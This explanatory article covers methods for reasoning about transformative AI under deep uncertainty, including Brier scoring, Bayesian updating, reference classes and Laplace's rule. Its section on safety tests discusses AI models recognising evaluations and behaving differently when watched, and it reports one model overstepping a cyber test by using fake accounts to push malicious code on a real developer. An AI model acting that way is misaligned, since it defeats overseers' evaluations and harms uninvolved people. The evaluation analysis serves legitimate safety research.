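# Methods of reasoning under deep uncertainty about transformative AI

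## What deep uncertainty is, and why forecasts of AI fall under it

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how something works, the probabilities of what may happen, or the value of the outcomes. The term comes from policy planning, where climate change is a standard example. Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also involve deep uncertainty. Some researchers think that AI will soon change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and that the change could end in human extinction. Others expect neither. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that people with similar backgrounds, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced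 AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, so training and access to information do not explain the disagreement. Nobody can measure the probabilities through repeated trials, yet governments and companies have to decide now what to build, fund and forbid.

### Risk and uncertainty

Most later writers start from a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Measurement needs a group of similar cases. In one of Knight's examples, champagne makers cannot tell which bottle will burst, but a nearly constant share of bottles does, so they treat the loss as a fixed cost and pass it on to their customers. Insurers do much the same with fires.

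Knight traced probabilities to three sources. Anyone can calculate the chances of a fair die. An insurer has to work out the chance that a building will burn by counting past fires. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither and has to rely on an estimate, because the decision is too unlike any other for a count of past decisions to be worth much.

Knight wrote that people in the manufacturer's position form a probability and then judge how far to trust it. He also thought that the fire and the factory differ only in degree, because nothing is wholly unique and anyone who accepts a loose enough notion of similarity can find a class of similar cases to count. He held that whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to a person who faces a single case on its own. His work therefore gives less support than his reputation suggests to those who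 reject numerical probabilities for unique events. He found it hard to imagine an intelligent person treating any single case as completely isolated, except a decision that stakes a whole fortune or a life. That exception bears on extinction, because after such a decision there may be no later bets to even out the result.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, took up the problem for policies whose effects run for decades. They borrowed the phrase "deep uncertainty" from a talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow and gave it their own definition. Uncertainty is deep, in their sense, if analysts lack at least one of three things, or if the people who have to decide dispute it:

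1. the models that describe how the parts of a system affect one another;
2. the probability distributions for the key variables in those models;
3. how to value the possible outcomes.

Later writers have reworded the list but kept its core. The list goes further than Knight's distinction because it includes disagreement as well as ignorance, so a question can be deeply uncertain even when each party feels sure of the answer. It also includes values, so two people who agree on every probability may still face deep uncertainty about what to do together. Lempert and colleagues concluded that planners should look for policies that do reasonably well across many futures (robust decision making) instead of searching for the best policy under one forecast.

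### How to score a probability

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. A single credence is hard to judge right or wrong, because a dry day doesn't show that a forecaster who gave rain a 70% chance was mistaken. With many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and forecasts at other probabilities match as well.

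Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score that now carries his name. It is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome. In the notation of the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, $f_t$ is the forecast for event number $t$, $o_t$ is 1 if that event happened and 0 if it did not, and $N$ is the number of events. The score $B$ is then

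$$B = \frac{(f_1-o_1)^2 + (f_2-o_2)^2 + \cdots + (f_N-o_N)^2}{N}$$

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. In this invented five-day example, one forecaster varies the forecast and another says 40% every day.

| Day | Varying forecast | Rain? | Squared error | Squared error of a constant 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.7 | yes | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.6 | no | 0.36 | 0.16 |
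| 4 | 0.2 | no | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.1 | no | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | | | 0.102 | 0.240 |

The second forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since it rained on two days in five, but the forecasts are nearly useless. Someone who said 50% every day would score 0.25. Good forecasts must be both calibrated and sharp, meaning close to 0 or 1 where the evidence allows.

### From dice to AI

Probabilities for dice rolls can be trusted without a track record, but weather forecasts need one, and theirs is enormous. Bickel, Floehr and Kim, in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, compared almost 13 million forecasts of rain and snow with two years of observations at 734 American weather stations. With so many cases, even small errors show up. In the colder half of the year, The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts gave precipitation an average chance of 24.8%, and it occurred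 21.6% of the time. Forecasts made seven days ahead averaged 16.6%, and precipitation occurred 21.7% of the time. Forecasters can use such figures to correct their errors.

In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how long it would take to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. In their scenario, the favourite in each election has an 89% chance of winning, and one forecaster knows this. With an election every four years, that forecaster needs seven elections, or 28 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than a pundit who treats every election as a coin flip. The forecaster needs 2,588 years to have the same chance of beating a rival who puts the favourite's chance at 85%.

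State results look like a way out, since each election supplies about fifty of them. They help little, because a polling error in one state tends to turn up in others. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single result (right or wrong), $\rho$ the correlation between states in the same year, $N$ the number of states and $T$ the number of elections, then Grimmer and colleagues give the variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy as

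$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{N T} + \frac{\sigma^2\rho}{T}$$

Adding states shrinks only the first term. With a correlation of 0.5, fifty states and four elections, the variance is 0.1275$\sigma^2$, about the same as for eight independent results, even though the forecaster has made two hundred predictions. The same arithmetic is a reason to be wary of long lists of successful AI forecasts, because twenty correct answers about AI in a single year may all depend on having guessed the general pace of progress.

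The effects of AI over the coming decades lie further along the scale than elections, and they meet all three parts of the definition. Experts disagree about how to model AI development, including whether present approaches can reach human-level general ability (Sarma and colleagues). They also disagree about probabilities, and Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that expert timelines for AI differ by orders of magnitude. Finally, people disagree about values. A government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may choose opposite policies because they weigh security against innovation differently.

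Institutions that require a likelihood before they plan can overlook some risks. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the British government's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those judged less likely than once in 100,000 years. Some published forecasts give severe AI risks a much higher likelihood than that, but the two-year limit can still exclude those risks.

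Some questions about AI are much easier to forecast. Sarma and colleagues find predictive signal in the growth of computing power and in capital investment, both of which people can measure and check within a few years. Deep uncertainty applies to particular questions, so a forecaster may be able to predict next year's computing capacity but have little evidence about how AI will affect society by 2100.

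### What an AI forecast is about

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy proposed this definition in 2016. Researchers also forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A system could meet their definition before it had changed society at all.

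Vague terms can make a forecast impossible to judge. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* includes a 1964 prediction that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast may have come true in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means access for thousands, millions or billions of people.

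Much of the confusion about AI forecasts comes from mixing up three targets. The first is capability, when a system can do a task, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when people use that capability widely in products and work. The third is social change, when the effects become measurable in productivity, jobs, security or relations between states. Computer scientists mostly forecast capability, while economists mostly forecast social change. Sarma and colleagues observe that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour before 2045 can both be right.

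How long the gaps last is disputed. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across whole sectors, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Forecast dates can also vary widely with the choice of target. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance of full automation of labour only by 2116. Sarma and colleagues treat full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But they also list the 69-year difference among the effects of question wording, so it cannot serve as an estimate of how long deployment takes.

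An AI system that can design a pathogen or break into critical networks may do harm before deployment, while only its developer has access to it. Safety measures therefore have to be based on capabilities, whereas policy on jobs can often wait for economic evidence.

### A claim that is hard to test

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The claim that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 is a useful test for any method of reasoning under deep uncertainty. Permanent disempowerment means that people survive but lose control over their future for good. Published estimates of the claim's probability differ enormously, partly because studies define the outcome differently, and several features of the claim keep evidence from settling it.

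A forecast of whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century concerns a single event. Whether or not the catastrophe happens, the outcome will be compatible with both a credence of 5% and a credence of 40%, and there is no set of similar centuries to check either figure against. The century also ends more than seventy years from now, so most of today's forecasters will not live to learn the outcome.

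People also disagree about which past cases to count. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky considers several starting points. If one counts the centuries of human existence and assumes a future about as long as the past, the chance that any given century is the most important one is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If one looks instead at how recently AI research began and how fast the effort has grown, the chance of AGI by 2100 is about 20%. These figures answer different questions, but each is a natural starting point for asking whether AI will transform the world this century, and they differ by a factor of at least 200.

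Forecasts also affect what people do. A frightening forecast may lead governments to impose precautions that prevent the predicted disaster, which makes the forecast seem mistaken. A forecast of rapid progress may attract investment that speeds it up. Sarma and colleagues note that influential models of AI progress increasingly shape expectations and investment.

A forecast of human extinction can be scored only if humanity survives. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a probability of 1% and another gives it 20%. If humanity survives, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.04, and the first forecaster does better because lower scores are better. If humanity goes extinct, the scores would be 0.98 and 0.64, which favours the second, but nobody would be alive to calculate them. A forecaster who cared only about the recorded score would therefore say zero whatever the evidence. Disempowerment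 might leave people alive to score the forecasts, but in 2100 they could not yet know that it was permanent.

Forecasters can test themselves on nearer events in the meantime. The results give some information about their skill, but good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about something without precedent.

Researchers approach such claims with seven main methods. In Bayesian updating, a person starts with a credence and revises it as evidence arrives. Base rates estimate an outcome's probability from how often it has occurred in past cases judged similar. Trend models extend measured series, such as computing power, to estimate when AI will reach some level of ability. In expert elicitation, researchers use a structured procedure to obtain probabilities or dates from people with relevant knowledge. A multi-step risk calculation divides the path to catastrophe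 into stages and multiplies their probabilities. Scenario analysis describes several coherent ways the future could go, with or without assigning them probabilities. Some decision rules let people compare policies without first agreeing on a probability.

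## Revising a probability as evidence arrives (Bayesian updating)

In Bayesian updating, a person starts with a prior (their credence before seeing the evidence), estimates how probable the evidence would be under each rival hypothesis, and calculates a posterior (their credence afterwards). The method is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman. Many people who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe rely on this method because it works for single events as well as repeated ones.

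### The rule and a worked example

For two rival hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and a piece of evidence $E$, Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the posterior odds and the first fraction on the right is the prior odds. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if $H_1$ is true than if $H_2$ is.

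A hypothetical forecaster gives a 20% probability to fast AI progress and 80% to steady progress, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. An AI system then reaches some milestone years early. The forecaster thinks this had a 10% probability under fast progress and a 1% probability under steady progress, a likelihood ratio of 10. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 10 to 4, so the probability of fast progress rises to 10/14, or about 71%.

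To estimate the risk of catastrophe, the forecaster also needs its probability under each kind of progress. Suppose it is 10% under fast progress and 2% under steady progress. The overall risk was then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6% before the milestone, and is 7.7% after it. A colleague who thinks early arrival had a probability of 3% under steady progress, but agrees about everything else, ends up at 5.6%.

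| | Before the milestone | After, if steady progress gave it 1% | After, if steady progress gave it 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in fast progress | 20% | 71% | 45% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 3.6% | 7.7% | 5.6% |

Evidence about what AI can do changes the estimate of risk only through conditional probabilities like these, and people dispute them. If someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 3% under fast progress and 2% under steady progress, the milestone raises their estimate only from 2.2% to 2.7%. Someone else might think that early AI would be safer because less computing hardware would exist to run copies of it. If they put the probability at 1% under fast progress and 3% under steady progress, the same milestone lowers their estimate from 2.6% to 1.6%. In the original example, no amount of evidence about speed can raise the estimate above 10%, so two people who see all the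 same milestones may still disagree about the danger.

The forecaster also has to consider how the news arrived. Suppose that journalists follow fifty independent milestones, each with the original probabilities of coming early, and report that at least one did. The probability of such a report is 99.5% under fast progress and 39.5% under steady progress. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 2.5, and the credence in fast progress rises to 39% instead of 71%. If the forecaster then learns that the other forty-nine did not come early, the credence drops to about 2%, far below where it started.

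A second early milestone may also add little evidence. If one technical advance produced both milestones, the second was likely under either hypothesis once the first had happened. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the second milestone would raise the credence from 71% to 79%, whereas an independent milestone with a ratio of 10 would raise it to 96%.

### Why follow the rule at all

One argument for Bayesian credences uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s treated a credence as the price at which a person would buy or sell a bet. Someone with a credence of 60% in rain and 60% in no rain would pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains and $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it stays dry, and so lose $20 either way.

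The philosopher David Lewis extended the argument to changes of credence. Suppose the forecaster plans to move to 50% after an early milestone, although the rule gives 71%. Today the forecaster will pay $71 for a ticket worth $100 if progress is fast, as long as the seller refunds the price if the milestone does not come early. A bookmaker sells that ticket and offers to buy it back for $50 after an early milestone. The bookmaker also sells a second ticket, worth $10 if the milestone comes early, for 28 cents, which is a fair price because the forecaster thinks an early milestone has a 2.8% chance. If the milestone does not come early, the forecaster loses the 28 cents. If it does, the forecaster loses $21 on the first ticket and gains $9.72 on the second, for a net loss of about $11.

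People can refuse to bet, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. The argument also does not apply to a forecaster who has no fixed plan for updating, because the bookmaker has to know beforehand how the forecaster will depart from the rule. Defenders of the argument answer that the monetary loss only illustrates the inconsistency of putting two prices on the same bet.

The other main argument concerns accuracy. In 1998 the philosopher of science James Joyce showed that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are credences that obey them and are more accurate whatever happens. With 60% on rain and 60% on no rain, the squared errors add up to 0.52 in either kind of weather, while 50% on each gives 0.50. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace (2006) extended this approach to updating. They showed that planning to follow Bayes' rule gives a person the best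 expected accuracy, judged by their present credences. In the milestone example, the forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.204 from moving to 71% after the milestone, and a worse score of 0.25 from moving to 50%. The argument also applies to forecasts of extinction, because a forecast can be accurate even if nobody survives to score it.

The two arguments support consistency between what someone believes now and what they will believe after learning more, but they don't show that the resulting probability is accurate. A forecaster calculates the expected score from existing credences, so someone with absurd priors will also expect to score best by following the rule.

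### Changes of mind that a forecaster can foresee

That consistency limits how far people can expect their own views to shift. A credence must equal the average of the credences that the person might hold after the evidence, weighted by how probable each outcome is:

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(H \mid \text{not } E)$$

Many writers call this conservation of expected evidence. In the example, the milestone has a 2.8% chance of coming early, which would raise the risk to 7.7%, and a 97.2% chance of not coming early, which would lower it to just under 3.5%. The weighted average is 3.6%, the forecaster's starting estimate. The average change has to be zero even when the likely direction is predictable. Here, the forecaster will almost certainly become slightly less worried, but the small chance of becoming much more worried exactly balances that.

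Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy, applied Bayesian updating to AI in the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Many people became more afraid of AI when they tried GPT-4. Carlsmith argues that those who already expected such progress should have been afraid beforehand. In his example, a person gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model, will be "scary smart". The person puts the probability of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with what people want) at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. Their current probability of catastrophe should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

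But distant dangers feel abstract. Asked today, the same person may guess only a 20% chance of catastrophe in the scary case, which gives an overall probability of 18%, and then jump to 50% when they see the actual model. Like Lewis's forecaster, they can lose money. They expect to value a ticket that pays $100 if catastrophe occurs at $20, so they will happily agree today to sell it for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. When that happens, they will value the ticket at $50.

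The averaging formula limits how likely a large rise in credence can be. If a person's credence is $c$ and has probability $q$ of rising to at least $x$ times $c$, then $c$ must be at least $q \times xc$, so $q$ can be no more than $1/x$. A person at 1% should therefore see at most a 10% chance of later reaching 10%. Carlsmith considers the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. Someone with that credence should see at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever getting evidence that raises it above 0.2%. The limit also applies to pessimists. A person who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%. Thorstad also doubts that anyone can estimate AI risk at all, and Carlsmith suspects that this is the larger disagreement between them.

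Some common positions are inconsistent with the rule. A sceptic may give AI catastrophe less than one chance in a thousand because no leading scientific journal has published the argument for it. If such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing, and would raise the sceptic's credence above 1%, the credence should already be above one in a thousand. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone worried about AI say in 2018 that empirical arguments could increase the concern, but only theoretical ones could reduce it. This violates the averaging formula, because if an observation would raise a credence, failing to make that observation must lower it, at least slightly.

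Carlsmith's own figures had the fault that the essay describes. In 2021 Carlsmith gave a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would build sufficiently advanced, goal-directed systems by then, which implied a risk of about 8% if such systems were built. On reflection, Carlsmith expected to be much more frightened than that when faced with machines that surpass people in science, strategy and persuasion, and soon more than doubled the 5% estimate.

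Some people who think catastrophe unlikely can still expect to grow more worried for a while. In an example Carlsmith takes from the researcher Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. A waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will tell them so. There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign, which would raise their risk to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably survivable should grow more worried as it approaches. But a passenger whose estimate jumps to 50% on seeing no sign has either learned something else or started with the wrong figure. The example also assumes that the passengers can't hear how big the waterfall is until late. If warning signs about AI appear early, people's worry should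 start moving towards the truth sooner.

Applying any of this takes judgement. Someone with a fear of flying should not raise their estimate of the chance of a crash today merely because they expect panic to raise it on the plane. Very small probabilities are especially likely to mislead. Carlsmith imagines someone who, pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, says one in $10^{50}$ and a moment later one in $10^{40}$. Read literally, the limit makes that change almost impossible, but the person was making up both numbers on the spot. Carlsmith advises people who find that an earlier estimate was badly wrong to drop it, even if the jump looks irrational given the old number.

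### Evidence from tests that a system can recognise

Good behaviour in a safety test is evidence that an AI system is safe only to the extent that a dangerous system would be less likely to behave well in the same test. A dangerous system would also pass if it could tell that it was in a test and had been trained, or had reason, to behave well in tests.

Suppose that a safe system always passes. A dangerous system passes whenever it recognises the test and 20% of the time when it does not. If $r$ is the chance of recognition, the likelihood ratio of a pass, in favour of safety, is

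$$\frac{1}{r + 0.2(1-r)}$$

The table starts from a 10% prior that the system is dangerous.

| Chance of recognising the test | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Credence that the system is dangerous after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 1.67 | 6.3% |
| 90% | 1.09 | 9.3% |

More tests help only if they differ in the features that reveal them as tests. If a dangerous system has an independent 90% chance of recognising each of ten tests, ten passes have a combined likelihood ratio of 2.3. If the tests instead share a feature that gives the system a 90% chance of recognising all ten and a 10% chance of recognising none, the ratio is 1.11, and a thousand more tests of the same kind would hardly improve it. A failure is still informative, because a safe system never fails in this simple model, but a dangerous system that recognises nine tests in ten fails only 8% of them.

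A system that recognises a test but behaves exactly as it would otherwise still gives the tester full information, so the tester has to know how much recognition changes behaviour. In November 2026 cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complained that the AI company Anthropic had offered little or no estimate of whether this awareness made its model Claude Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic had used tools that read a model's internal states to look for signs that it treated audits as tests. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge model connected such signs to a concrete choice that Mythos 5.2 made, against 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

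An incident with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, led to a dispute of the same form. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had left its internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both explanations predict good behaviour, so observing more of it in similar tests cannot settle the matter. Investigators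 would need a situation where the explanations predict different behaviour, such as one the model takes to be real.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to weigh this kind of evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 (METR, 2026). METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about the sensitivity of its alignment assessment, which is the chance that the assessment flags a dangerous model. The model's awareness of being tested might have reduced that sensitivity, which helps determine the likelihood ratio of a clean result.

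Anthropic returned to the subject in August with a 186-page report on several catastrophic risks. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic bases this partly on its experience with earlier models and on how it trained the current ones, which together serve as something like a prior. It then adds an alignment assessment of the current models as evidence. It lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes.

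METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If a method would give the same reassuring result at high risk as at low risk, that result has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk. Because the reviewers' conclusion rests mainly on the models' limited capabilities, it will weaken as models improve. Tests could also miss some capabilities, since Anthropic acknowledges that its models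 might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. The veto calls for the same kind of adjustment as when journalists report only early milestones, because a reassuring review is weaker evidence if the company could have blocked an alarming one. This is less of a concern here because the published criticism was severe.

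Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks that the underlying science is too immature for outsiders to verify companies' claims about safety. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that training may have taught models to do well on the published tests of alignment. A dangerous model could then pass those tests without recognising them as tests. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. This would clearly help Bayesian readers, because a bare verdict of "low risk" mixes the evidence with the evaluator's priors, and readers with different priors cannot separate the two.

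### Where priors come from

Critics of Bayesian estimates of AI risk often object that the starting probability is arbitrary. One old response is to give every possibility equal weight, but the result then depends on how one divides the possibilities. If the only possibilities listed are fast progress and steady progress, each gets a half. Adding slow progress cuts each to a third, although nobody has learned anything. Another response is to start from the record of similar cases, as Laplace's rule does with a count of past successes and failures, but then people have to agree on which cases are similar.

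Many Bayesians accept that priors are partly personal but argue that evidence will make them matter less. Suppose one person gives a hypothesis a probability of 1% and another gives it 50%. After three independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 10 in its favor, their probabilities are 91% and 99.9%. The two converge like this only if neither started at zero, because no evidence can move a probability of zero.

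It also works only if the evidence is strong and the two people agree on the likelihoods. The ten recognisable safety tests, with a combined likelihood ratio of 1.11, would move the same two people only from 1% to 1.1% and from 50% to 53%. The forecasters who disagreed about whether fast progress was dangerous moved in opposite directions after the same milestone. Priors about existential risk from AI may keep mattering for a long time, because no catastrophe has yet occurred and people dispute the likelihoods.

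Bayesians can still show how a conclusion depends on the prior. A forecaster can publish the likelihood ratio separately, so that readers can apply it to their own priors, or state what prior a conclusion would require. With a likelihood ratio of 10, for example, a person needs a prior of about 9% to reach even odds. Others use a range of priors and report the range of results, which leads to imprecise probabilities. These methods don't remove the disagreement, but they help people see whether they disagree about the prior or the likelihood ratio.

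### Hypotheses that nobody has thought of

Bayes' rule divides probability among the hypotheses on a list, but the true one may not be on it. In the late nineteenth century, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. They considered an undiscovered planet, clouds of dust and a small change to Newton's law. General relativity, which explained the shift in 1915, was not on their list because Einstein had not yet developed it.

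The usual remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", and give it some probability. Suppose the forecaster gives it 10% and scales the others down to 18% for fast progress and 72% for steady progress. The forecaster must now estimate how probable the early milestone was if the truth is something nobody has imagined. If that estimate is 1%, the posterior for fast progress is 69%, close to the earlier answer. If it is 50%, the posterior for fast progress is only 24%, and the catch-all gets 66%. In that case, the risk of catastrophe depends mostly on how dangerous the unimagined possibility is, and could be anything from 3% to 69%.

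One Bayesian reply is to claim only the relative odds of the listed hypotheses. The odds between fast and steady progress are still 10 to 4, whatever the probability of the catch-all. The philosopher Abner Shimony, who discussed the catch-all in 1970, doubted that anyone could give it meaningful numbers. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn (2016) developed a version of Bayesianism in which a person can leave the catch-all's probability blank and treat all other probabilities as conditional on one of the listed hypotheses being true. This avoids an arbitrary number, but a government deciding how much to spend on prevention needs more than the relative odds of two hypotheses.

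A rough allowance for unimagined possibilities may be better than none. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) argued that an estimate of a very small risk should include the chance that the argument behind it is mistaken. If a calculation gives a risk of one in a billion but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the risk given such a flaw is one in a thousand, the total risk is about one in a million, nearly all of it from the possible flaw. For larger estimates, the correction can raise or lower the figure, because the unimagined possibilities include ways for AI to turn out well.

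Philosophers and economists use the term "unawareness" for never having considered a possibility, and they disagree about what a person should do on becoming aware of one. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) proposed making room for the new possibility by reducing the probabilities of the old ones in proportion, which keeps the ratios between them unchanged. The forecaster made room for the catch-all this way, since 18 to 72 is still 1 to 4. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson (2021) objected that the new possibility may change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. For example, a forecaster who first considers that AI could speed up AI research has reason to think fast progress more likely relative to steady progress, even without a new observation.

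In such cases a Bayesian can estimate what prior the new hypothesis would have deserved and how well it predicts the existing evidence, then recalculate all the probabilities. The betting and accuracy arguments give little guidance on choosing that prior, because they assume that a person can list the possibilities in advance.

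## Base rates and the choice of reference class

Many people take their starting probability from a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in similar past cases. Those cases are the reference class, and forecasting from them is called the outside view. The inside view means forecasting from the details of the current case, such as the plan, the people and the obstacles they foresee.

### Why the outside view works for ordinary projects

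In the late 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people who make predictions concentrate on the details of the case and neglect how similar cases turned out. Kahneman had seen this happen in a team writing a high-school course on judgement and decision making in Israel. The members expected to take between eighteen months and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how earlier teams had done. The expert's own estimate had been as hopeful as the others', but he recalled that about 40% of such teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

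In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, describes two experiments that found the same pattern. In the first, people who had made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only had to name a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. In the second, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before, which was also when they said they had finished similar work in the past.

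Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The planner chooses a class of finished projects, finds out how far their costs overran, and adjusts the new estimate to match. Under guidance Flyvbjerg helped write for the British transport ministry in 2004, rail planners added 40% to the estimated cost for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

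Base rates work for railway projects because there are many finished railways, and a new one differs from them about as much as they differ from one another. Planners don't need to know whether bad soil, a design change or an optimistic bid will cause problems, because the record already includes all three.

### Laplace's rule

Nobody has a record of past arrivals of human-level AI, but one can count the years in which researchers tried and failed to build it. Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to use such a count when he asked how sure a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose that each year has the same unknown chance $p$ of success, and that before seeing any evidence one treats every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). The probability of $n$ failures in a row is then the average of $(1-p)^n$ over all those values, which is $1/(n+1)$. The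 probability of $n+m$ failures in a row is $1/(n+m+1)$. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next $m$ years will also fail, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

$$P(\text{success within } m \text{ years} \mid n \text{ failures}) = \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

AI researchers usually date their field to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. After 70 years without human-level AI, the chance of getting it in the next ten is 10/81, or about 12%. Someone who thinks serious attempts began only in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, counts 14 years of failure and gets 10/25, or 40%. Both estimates rest on the same facts about AI and differ only in when the count starts.

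The uniform prior causes a worse problem. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, pointed out that it implies researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast, and an estimate that starts far too high will still be too high after 70 failures.

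### Davidson's refinement

Davidson let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, $1/N$, instead of fixing it at a half. Each failed year then adds one to the denominator, so after $n$ failures the chance for the next year is $1/(N+n)$. The chance of success within $m$ years becomes

$$\frac{m}{N+n+m-1}$$

and Laplace's rule is the special case $N = 2$. Davidson called the results "semi-informative priors", because they use some general knowledge about research but nothing about how AI works. The next table applies the formula to the ten years from the end of 2026.

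| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

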